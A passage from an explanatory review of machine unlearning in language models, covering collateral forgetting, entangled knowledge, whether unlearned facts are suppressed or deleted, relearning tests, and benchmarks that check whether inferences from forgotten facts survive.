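If the dot product is positive, the model also starts to forget record $i$, even though no one requested its removal. If it is close to zero, the model's prediction of record $i$ barely changes for now. If it is negative, the model gets better at predicting record $i$.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried to make it forget personal details in them. In one test, they gave each unlearning method only a fifth of the records to forget. Before unlearning, the model answered 14.5% of direct questions about the details correctly. After unlearning with gradient ascent, it answered 0.49% correctly for those records and 0.43% for the rest, so the forgetting had spread to records the method was not given.

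The model tended to forget an unlisted record more when its gradient was more similar to those of the listed records. The correlation was 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Gradient similarity therefore explains about half of the variation in forgetting under gradient ascent and less than a third under NPO. Similarity between the model's internal representations was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of at most 0.36. Closeness in a graph of who had emailed whom had almost no correlation with forgetting (about −0.05).

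The graph contained no logical connections, so the last result does not show that forgetting ignores them. Nobody can work out two people's phone numbers from the fact that they exchanged emails. Some personal details do follow from others, as the example of Lucy's whereabouts shows, although Chen and colleagues regard personal details as isolated facts, unlike general knowledge. All the Enron questions also used the same template, which may have made their gradients more alike and helped forgetting spread.

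The finding has different implications for the two methods that use maps of connected facts. DUMIC puts every fact it chooses on the forget list, so it doesn't need forgetting to spread from one fact to connected facts, and the Enron result doesn't count against its choice of paths. But the confidence figures it uses as costs don't measure how far the damage from removing a fact would spread. A better cost might include how closely a fact's gradient matches those of knowledge worth keeping.

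NEDS is more vulnerable because it protects a target's neighbours on the map, and the facts most at risk may be elsewhere. If the model stores all addresses in a similar way, removing John's address might have little effect on its knowledge that Lucy is visiting him and a much larger effect on its knowledge of strangers' addresses.

### Facts with many connections

Some facts may be harder to remove cleanly because they are connected to so many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, a study they have since revised, measured these connections in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They drew a graph for each subject, linking names that appear together. They call a question more entangled if it involves more names that are close to the subject's central figures. Its score is

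$$\sum_{n} f(n)\times 0.85^{\,h(n)},$$

where $f(n)$ is how often the question mentions the name $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links from that name to the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry once and a character two links away once would score $1+0.85^2\approx1.72$.

The researchers tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and compared each question's score with whether the model answered it correctly:

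| Model | Correlation between entanglement and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After Who's Harry Potter | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Well-connected facts were easier to recall before unlearning. They were the most likely to remain after unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method, but the most likely to be lost after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many others on the forget list, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

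They also trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the best version ranked them correctly 83% of the time. Some of that success has little to do with entanglement, because the program also received the model's size and the unlearning method as inputs, and the data included models that had not undergone unlearning.

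If the explanation about shared weights is right, widening a forget set is risky when a fact that supports the target also connects to many others. That fact could be hard to remove with one method, while another method could remove much else along with it. However, the correlations after unlearning are weak. Every fact in the study also belonged to the subject that the developer wanted to remove, so the study did not measure how much wanted knowledge disappeared along with well-connected facts.

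### When wanted and unwanted knowledge meet in one question

Benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained knowledge in separate questions, but a real question can involve both. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a biological weapon. Hu and colleagues think it is unclear how a model that has forgotten biological weapons should answer.

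Most of their tests are simpler and join a question about a forgotten subject to an unrelated question that the model should still be able to answer. For example, one prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and then asks for the name of a kingdom in another series of novels. The table shows how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question remained after gradient ascent, where 1 would mean all of it.

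| Forgotten subject | Wanted question alone | Joined to a forgotten question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Biological and other weapons | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Famous people | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Hu and colleagues give no matching scores for the original model, which might also answer differently when it gets two questions at once. Some of the drop may therefore not be due to unlearning. In one of their examples, though, the original model explained Euler's theorem, a result in number theory, after a question about a virus, while the unlearned model produced nothing useful about the theorem.

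They also took multiple-choice questions on general subjects and replaced a wrong option with a term from the forgotten material. The correct answer stayed the same, but the accuracy of a model treated with RMU fell from 61% to 50%. The change had little effect on models treated with gradient ascent or NPO.

This damage is avoidable, because a model retrained without the virus texts should still answer the number theory question. The Botox question is harder, because the way the toxin blocks nerve signals explains both its medical use and its danger. The joined questions do not measure how much a model must lose when the same fact supports both useful and dangerous knowledge.

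### What better methods and models could save

How a model stores its knowledge also affects how much unlearning damages its other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles. They used selective gradient masking for different shares of the training, so that biology was stored more separately from other subjects in some models than in others. They left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

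Under two of the three unlearning methods, the models that separated biology best lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled model at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, the improvement was only about 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. The data and methods were the same throughout, so forgetting biology did not require the extra loss in the entangled models. Someone editing a finished model still has to work with whatever entanglement its training produced. The models lost more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and other subjects close to biology than of distant ones, partly because the unlearning methods did nothing to protect the closer subjects.

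Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect such neighbouring knowledge in existing models. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model, such as questions about repairing software flaws, and finds the main directions in which they move its activations. Let the columns of $V$ be these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The method then replaces any proposed weight change $\Delta W$ with

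$$\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

The bracketed term removes the part of an activation that lies along the protected directions. An activation made up entirely of those directions becomes zero before it reaches the weight change, so the edit doesn't affect it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 8% of the dimensions captured, on average, 95% of the harmless activity, which left most dimensions available for unlearning.

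One version of the method cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matching harmless questions. Gemma-3-4B's compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Another version lowered Gemma's accuracy on Li and colleagues' cybersecurity questions by only 2 points, to 39.1%. The accuracy of IBM's Granite fell about 7 points to 31.5%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The method avoids most of the damage but leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in place.

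Like AlphaEdit and NEDS, it may also protect the harmless knowledge that someone could use to infer a dangerous conclusion. To prevent that inference, the developer would have to leave some of this knowledge unprotected and accept its loss.

How much supporting knowledge has to be removed depends on the target. For Lucy it is a single fact, but for a toxin's formula it is enough chemistry to block every route to that formula, and none of these experiments measured how much that would be. In Bogen and colleagues' health example, the guess about $p_0$ relies on the same link between background and illness that a doctor might need, so even a perfect editing method could not remove the link for one purpose and keep it for the other.

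## Whether edited knowledge is gone or only suppressed

After editing a model to remove a supporting fact, such as John's address, a developer still has to check whether the edit removed the fact or only stopped the model from stating it. If the address itself is the secret, stopping the model from stating it may be enough. But a model can infer the target from a supporting fact that it never states.

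*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines the difference between suppressed and deleted knowledge in a network small enough to measure each part separately. The network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers, then reconstructs the list. Training can push the output for one feature close to zero while leaving the compressed version unchanged. Changing only that output's bias, a constant added at the end, can then make the network recognise the feature again. In other cases, training also weakens the feature's contribution inside the network.

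### Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing others

When a model quickly relearns a forgotten fact, it may have kept the fact all along, or the new training may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a test that separates these explanations. They collect facts for which knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. Any held-out fact that returns must have still been in the weights, because the retraining did not supply it.

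They define removal with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $Y$ the answer to a question. Full removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. A model that had completely forgotten this date would have the same weights if the true date had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

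Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They retrained it on 628 facts from each set and tested it on another 157. Three of the four sets contained facts from the model's original training: dates of 20th-century events, general academic questions, and a filtered version of Li and colleagues' questions about weapons. The fourth contained random birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. To remove the facts, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%.

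The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, after both have had the same retraining. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on forgotten facts remained high after retraining, even when the unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

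For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *TOFU* and EDU-RELAT also use fine-tuning to teach their invented facts, so they may overstate both how well a method deletes facts and how well it prevents inferences.

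A high recovery rate is stronger evidence that knowledge was suppressed than a low rate is that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case in which they taught a model birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

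### Telling storage from inference

This design deliberately excludes inference. Deeb and Roger could not use Li and colleagues' full set of weapons questions because some questions shared information and others tested skills. They also note that the method can't test whether a model has lost an ability such as programming, since programming examples help a model with other programming tasks.

Suppose a tester retrained a model on Lucy's visit and John's address, then asked where Lucy will be on Saturday. If the model answered correctly, it might have stored the conclusion already or just deduced it. To deal with the scope problem, a developer needs to know both whether the weights still contain the supporting facts and whether the model can still reach the conclusion. Deeb and Roger's test helps only with the first question.

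Their definition of removal covers only answers that nobody can realistically guess, but it would still be very demanding for an inferred fact. If a model's weights encode both Lucy's Saturday visit to John and his address, they always carry information about where she will be, because if John lived in Boston, the weights would encode a different address and Lucy would be in Boston that day. Reducing the mutual information to zero would mean removing at least one of the two facts, as deep unlearning does.

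Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, separated storage from inference by comparing models that had unlearned a skill with models that had never been trained on it. The skill was responding to check in chess. Some models learned it from chess games and then unlearned it. Others were trained on the same games but were never rewarded for predicting a reply to check.

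Both groups were then trained a little more, still without that reward. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent were again putting 81–91% of their probability on legal replies, counting only legal moves and moves that left the king in danger. For the never-trained models, this share changed by less than 3 percentage points. The extra training was the same, so the difference must come from something the unlearned models had kept.

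Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without a single check, and these models still learned much of the skill of answering check from the rest of chess. At the first check in a game, they ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. They were worse than the fully trained models at recognising which replies were legal.

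When the researchers restored the missing training signal, chess models never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as unlearned models did. The gap was much smaller for a grammatical skill in models trained on web text, where never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much. But at their most advanced stage, the never-trained chess models needed less than 8% of the data a new model needed, so fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a model kept a skill. A relearning test needs a never-trained model for comparison.

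### Why harmless training can bring facts back

Forgotten content sometimes returns after further training on harmless text, an effect researchers call benign relearning. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, *BLUR*, had suggested that text on a related topic restores the most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that this comparison had used more training steps for some texts than for others. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. When the forgotten content was Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

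They then tested the effect of wording on *TOFU*, using a model that was meant to forget the full names of several invented authors. One set of training examples contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about different authors' full names, in the usual wording. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back none of the forgotten answers, although its questions contained the authors' names. Training on the second set quickly brought back names that did not appear in it.

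The names returned because many *TOFU* answers begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this shared phrasing more than the names. Training on similar sentences restored both the phrasing and the names. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps. The model also retained more information about other authors, and its average score on them rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

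This finding does not undermine Deeb and Roger's conclusion, because familiar wording can help a model express a date but can't supply the correct one. But it makes negative results harder to trust. A tester who had retrained only on other questions about the same authors would have concluded that the names were gone. For latent information, the danger is that an edit suppresses sentences of the form "John lives in..." but leaves the address available for deductions.

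*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is fragile because existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. A method that targets the minor directions reduced recovery on Li and colleagues' questions and on the historical dates.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues classified forgetting by whether further training reverses it and whether it damages other knowledge. With several methods, Yi-6B kept most of its other knowledge after a single unlearning request, but retraining restored much of the forgotten material. They also found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible. In the single-request tests, however, they retrained the model on the forgotten texts themselves, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

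### Restoring features in image classifiers

Other researchers look for forgotten information in a network's internal activations. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Suppression or Deletion*, 2026) studied image classifiers that were meant to forget one class, such as birds. They identified features specific to that class using a sparse autoencoder, the same tool PISCES uses to find a concept's features. Then they altered those features in the unlearned network and checked whether its remaining layers recognised birds again.

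If $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{unl}}$ are a feature's values in the original and unlearned networks, the restored value is

$$\hat h=h_{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}}),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

Most of the 12 methods tested were reversible in this way. But the test may exaggerate how much information the unlearned network kept. If a feature had a value of 1 in the original network and 0.2 after unlearning, the test sets it to 8.2, far above its original strength. A correct answer then shows that the later layers can still turn such features into the label "bird", but it is weaker evidence about whether the earlier layers still produce them.

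Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, instead kept the network's features fixed and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on them. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Before either test, every network in the table was at most 6% accurate on that class.

| Network | After restoration (Jang and colleagues) | With a linear probe (Gao and colleagues) |
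|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 99.4% | 77.4% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 100.0% | 74.8% |
| Unlearned with UNSIR | 86.7% | 85.3% |

The retrained networks also score highly, so a high score does not prove that unlearning failed. Jang and colleagues started theirs from a network already trained on a much larger image collection, and retraining did not remove what it had learned there. Gao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch without the forgotten class, and it still scored 77.4% because features learned from other classes help to recognise the missing one. That ability resembles latent information, since it survives even exact unlearning. Only the amount by which a score exceeds the retrained network's suggests that traces of the forgotten images remain, and SCRUB scored slightly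 below the retrained network.

Gao and colleagues also found that changing only the final layer could reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. They propose tying the final layer to the average features of each class, so that the network can't forget a class just by changing that layer. Combining this with UNSIR lowered the probe's accuracy to 31.2%. They report that their approach consistently leaves less information than retraining, but on CIFAR-10 two of the five combinations left more. Jang and colleagues found that EU-K, a method that resets whole layers, kept accuracy at zero in every restoration test.

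Both papers leave language models to future work, and their results only partly apply to them. An image classifier shown a photograph of a bird only has to tell the bird apart from other things, but a language model asked for John's address has to retrieve it from its weights or infer it, because the question doesn't contain it. An image classifier also has a separate output for each class, whereas a language model has no output reserved for one person's address. The general warning still applies, because a model's answers can change much more than its activations do.

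### Measuring how deep an edit goes in a language model

Three of Jang's co-authors developed a test for language models. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model and see whether the original can still predict the forgotten answer. They do the same with a model retrained without the facts. At layer $l$, let $a_l$ be the drop in the answer's log-probability when the activations come from the retrained model, and $b_l$ the drop when they come from the unlearned one. The score for a fact is

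$$\frac{\sum_l a_l\,\min\!\big(1,\max(0,b_l/a_l)\big)}{\sum_l a_l},$$

using only the layers where $a_l$ is above a small threshold. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that the edit erased it as thoroughly as retraining would.

The researchers tested eight methods on a 1-billion-parameter model using the *TOFU* benchmark. A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that had not. Only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77 in the version with the best overall balance of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67. One model that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on names, book titles and other details.

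A low score shows that the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. The unlearned model might not be able to use the fact in a deduction, and Lee, Kim and Jo leave multi-step reasoning as an open question. They also relied on facts taught by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an unlearned model can use what it has kept. The researchers restored a substantial amount of forgotten information by adding a vector to the model's activations while it answered, even though they had derived the vector from other authors.

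### When suppression is enough

Most of these tests change a model's weights or activations, which someone using a chatbot through a website can't do. If the developer keeps the weights private, preventing the model from disclosing a fact may be enough. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept that this is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs. Deeb and Roger also grant that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach.

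*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can recover it while the weights stay the same. It says RMU and NPO meet this definition, but accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Erasure in this sense is hard to verify because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger note that RMU resisted many automated attempts to elicit forgotten knowledge before people succeeded with prompts they wrote by hand. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* accordingly treats suppression as a defence only under standard conditions.

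Whether suppression is enough also depends on what happens to the model later. If a company trains a hosted model further, or lets customers fine-tune it, the training could accidentally restore forgotten content, so the developer would need to repeat the tests after each update. Anyone can download the weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its developer can't rely on filters or control later training, and recovery after retraining is a realistic concern.

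Yoon, Jun and No add that refusing to answer is not enough when the purpose is to remove what a model gained from certain data. For example, a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of that training. But they judge success by comparison with retraining without that data, so preventing a model from making an inference from data it was allowed to keep is, in their terms, a matter of policy rather than unlearning.

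Whether suppression works for latent information depends largely on which fact the developer suppresses. Suppressing John's address may fail even on a hosted model, because a user can ask an ordinary question about Lucy's Saturday and the model can use the address without stating it. The developer could instead suppress answers about Lucy's whereabouts, which targets the conclusion however the model reaches it, but would then have to recognise every answer that reveals it, including advice to pack for the weather in Washington.

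## What tests would show that consequences were forgotten

Suppose a developer has edited a model so that it no longer says where Lucy will be on Saturday. The model may still hold the facts that imply where she will be, and it may still use her location to answer other questions, such as whether she could attend a lecture at the Smithsonian that afternoon. A thorough test would cover both the facts that imply the forgotten statement and the facts that follow from it. The best-known benchmarks mostly check the forgotten statements themselves.

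### What the standard benchmarks check

*TOFU*, the benchmark about invented authors, compares an edited model with one retrained without the authors to be forgotten. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) introduced the unlearning method ULD, which scored 0.99 out of 1 on the task of forgetting 1% of the authors.

*MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 wrote the questions for the MUSE knowledge test from excerpts, with instructions that each answer be "extracted verbatim, character-by-character from the excerpt". These instructions rule out answers that the text only implies. WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark about weapons, is a fixed list of multiple-choice questions, and unlearning looks successful when a model does no better than guessing.

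A short list of questions can also miss most of what the text states. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) broke the *MUSE* texts into individual facts and found that *MUSE*'s questions covered 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. Their program, LUCID, generated roughly four questions for each fact it tested, more than 180,000 in all. These revealed thousands of remembered facts that the original questions had missed.

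Even 180,000 questions about stated facts would not catch an inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Asked directly, it no longer gives the right answer, so it passes. But it still knows that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. (Meteorites form craters too, so the deduction isn't airtight, but few people would get it wrong.)

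### Judging what an outsider could infer

The paper behind that example describes a test for such cases. The test uses Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and, for each model, 200 facts that it had learned from among those in YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts. After unlearning, a program starts from the subject of the target fact and queries the edited model about possible facts connected to it, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. It repeats this for the people and things in each fact that gets a "Yes", up to three steps from the start.

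The program keeps a fact only if the model answers "Yes" and is not too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the three answers' probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often the model is right:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A model that is 90% sure of "Yes" and divides the rest equally between two other answers has an entropy of 0.57 bits. The cutoff is 1 bit, the entropy of a model evenly split between "Yes" and one other answer.

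Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads the collected facts and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the target from them alone. If $f$ is the rating before unlearning and $f'$ the rating afterwards, the effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

$$\frac{f-f'}{f}$$

over all the targets. A fall from 5 to 2, for example, counts as 0.6. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score from the target fact alone.

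They tested five unlearning methods with various settings, for a total of 40 combinations. All 40 scored lower on effectiveness when the judge could use supporting facts. The table shows four of them. Its last column gives the share of unrelated neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model and method | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
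|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, trained on sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, trained on questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama, gradient ascent on all weights, trained on questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% |
| Qwen, SCRUB with LoRA, trained on sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 74.6% |

The two NPO rows differ only in how the researchers wrote the forget set. Training on questions seems far more effective, but those questions had the same three options as the test. The training may partly have suppressed the answer "Yes" to questions in that format, without removing facts that would still appear in the model's ordinary conversation.

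Some of the judge's inferences are also debatable. In one case, a model no longer gave a confident answer on whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. It still associated the firm with a property company, Brookfield Office Properties, and identified that company as the building's owner. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two associations. They make it a good guess but don't prove it, since a company can own buildings by many architects. A good guess may still be enough for an intruder seeking private information.

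The researchers compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students for 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The students sometimes missed ways to infer the target when there were 50 to 100 facts to read, and the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps. The researchers also read the judge's explanations and found no case where it had used outside knowledge.

This method tests whether a capable outsider could infer the target from facts the edited model confirms, not whether the model would make the inference itself. The search also depends on YAGO3-10 for candidate facts to ask about, so it is much better suited to famous people and places than to someone like Lucy.

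### Asking the model indirect questions

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) question the model that is to be edited. (This is a different team from Shah, Hu and Le, who studied well-connected facts in Harry Potter.) Before unlearning, their program prompts the model for facts about a person, such as Stephen King, then for facts about each person and thing in the answer, and so on. This produces a map of the model's knowledge, with about 140 entries per person after three steps. The model also labels which facts on the map should be lost if King is forgotten, so no person has to decide.

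The program turns the map into questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step to answer, and "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two. Shah and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with targets from RWKU, the benchmark about real people. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, and its last column covers facts the model should have kept.

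| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Facts one link from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

On average, unlearned models kept about 20% of their original accuracy on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions. ULD, which had scored almost perfectly on *TOFU*, did best overall but still answered more than a quarter of the three-step questions. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-step question with an alias raised average accuracy by another 2.4 points. Prompting the models to work through two-step questions one step at a time made almost no difference.

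To explain the pattern, Shah and colleagues examined which layers of the original model identified each answer. For direct questions, it was mostly the middle layers. For two-step questions, the early layers identified the book and later ones identified the author. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the usual route to a fact and leaves others open. This is plausible, but they analyzed the model before unlearning, so their results do not establish which routes survived.

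Like the question about the Challenger disaster, nearly all of these tests retrieve a stated fact indirectly, so they don't test whether a model can infer something new. They do show that a model can keep using a fact it no longer states, so deleting a supporting fact, such as John's address, may not stop the model from drawing inferences from it.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, varies both the logic of the questions and the number of steps. The forgotten fact is always a premise, and the question must not mention it. For example, one question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without naming France. Others require the model to eliminate alternatives, apply a general rule or reason backwards from something false.

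At first, multi-step questions did not always recover more information from a model than direct questions did. Answers to simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph were harder to suppress than answers to direct questions in only 10 of 18 combinations of model and method. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent removed 72% of the model's accuracy on direct questions and 83% on chains, but only 33% on questions answerable by elimination. Two newer methods, PALU and AS, sometimes made models more accurate on questions that required applying a rule or reasoning backwards.

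The difference was clearer when the researchers tried to recover what the models had apparently forgotten. They used three techniques:

- sampling the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one
- repeating the key words of the question
- rounding the weights to a lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made.

Answers to multi-step questions were recovered at a higher rate than answers to direct questions in 40 of the 54 comparisons. For Llama after gradient ascent, random sampling recovered 42% of the forgotten answers to direct questions and 56% of those to multi-step questions. Rounding the weights recovered 86% and 89%, respectively. A developer who tests only the full-precision model's most likely answer could therefore badly overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

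Dahal and colleagues' benchmark, GONE, provides evidence to the contrary, because NEDS got a perfect forgetting score on its multi-hop questions. But NEDS scored only 0.725 on reversed questions, so some ways to retrieve the facts may have remained. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a method can earn one while every fact is still in the model. In-context unlearning, which adds instructions to the prompt and doesn't change the weights, scored 0.950 on the same multi-hop questions, with a refusal rate of 71.5%.

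Most measures of collateral loss can penalise a method for forgetting a fact that implies the target, which rewards leaving the inference possible. To avoid this in GONE, Dahal and colleagues excluded retained facts that they could link to the target's answer in three steps or fewer. When the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, a method can lose points for forgetting where he was born, but not for forgetting where he received an award.

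### Text derived from the forget set

If a model has forgotten a novel, it should presumably also be worse at predicting fan fiction based on it. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then using NPO to unlearn one of the novels. A common test for whether a text was in the training data suggested that the model had forgotten some fan fiction much less than the rest. It tended to forget least the sentences whose internal representations were furthest from the novel's.

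The model's direct training on the fan fiction, which the unlearning did not target, could explain that result. A model retrained on everything except the novel would recognise the fan fiction too.

In their main experiment, the researchers generate new sentences from the forget set rather than relying on fan fiction. They first train a copy of the model on the forget set and look for sentences that this training makes more likely. Then they repeatedly rephrase those sentences to move their representations away from those of the original text. Finally, they discard any that no longer read fluently, that the extra training barely affects, or that are still too close to the original. They keep about 100 sentences for each forget set.

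The researchers unlearned three forget sets (a novel, toxic comments and biology papers related to weapons) from three models with two methods, and applied seven common measures of forgetting to each result. They counted a measure as inconsistent if its average for the new sentences differed from its average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). The new sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of those cases and more forgotten in the other 9. The novel accounted for 38 of the 77, the biology papers for 22 and the toxic comments for 17.

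Jia and colleagues chose the sentences to expose weaknesses in the measures, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails in ordinary use. Their criterion for relatedness is also loose. Training on a novel can make a sentence more likely because of its style, even if nothing in the sentence follows from the plot. Without a retrained model for comparison, we don't know how likely these sentences would be if the model had never seen the novel.

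The paper distinguishes between two aims of unlearning, which may be its most useful contribution. Data-level unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples, which suits many privacy requests. Knowledge-level unlearning should remove everything a model could learn or derive from those examples, which is closer to what people want for copyright or safety. Jia and colleagues argue that researchers often judge knowledge-level unlearning with tests designed for data-level unlearning.

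### Whether a retrained model is the right standard

The natural standard for data-level unlearning is a model retrained without the data. This standard is too low for latent information, because the retrained model may itself infer the target, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. In Lucy's case, a developer who did nothing would get a perfect score.

The opposite mistake is to penalise a model for knowledge that retraining would have left in place. Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in the *MUSE* forget sets also appeared in the retain sets. For the news articles, LUCID removed these shared facts, reducing the total from 24,763 to 16,912. Leaving them in the test had raised one measure of overlap with the correct answers from 19.7% to 26.1%, making unlearned models appear to remember more than they should. But LUCID removes a fact only if the retain set states exactly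 the same relation between the same two things. If the retain set only implies the fact, it stays in the test as something the model should have forgotten.

Matching a retrained model may also be impossible for a large group of methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local unless the developer adds a retain-set loss. Developers usually train language models in stages, and the paper examines whether the order of those stages affects the result of unlearning.

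They proved their result for linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent. Let $X$ contain the inputs of those examples, $y$ the correct outputs and $\eta$ the step size. Each step changes the weights as follows:

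$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}(X\theta_{t-1}-y).$$

Subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes $y$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0.$$

Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by a number greater than 1 in every direction that the forgotten examples cover. If that number is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, so at most one of them can stay close to any single retrained model.

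A retrained model also depends on the order of its training, so each of the two models could be judged against its own retrained version. The methods would still fail in the linear case, because the two retrained models would be a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep diverging. Eventually, at least one unlearned model must be far from its retrained version.

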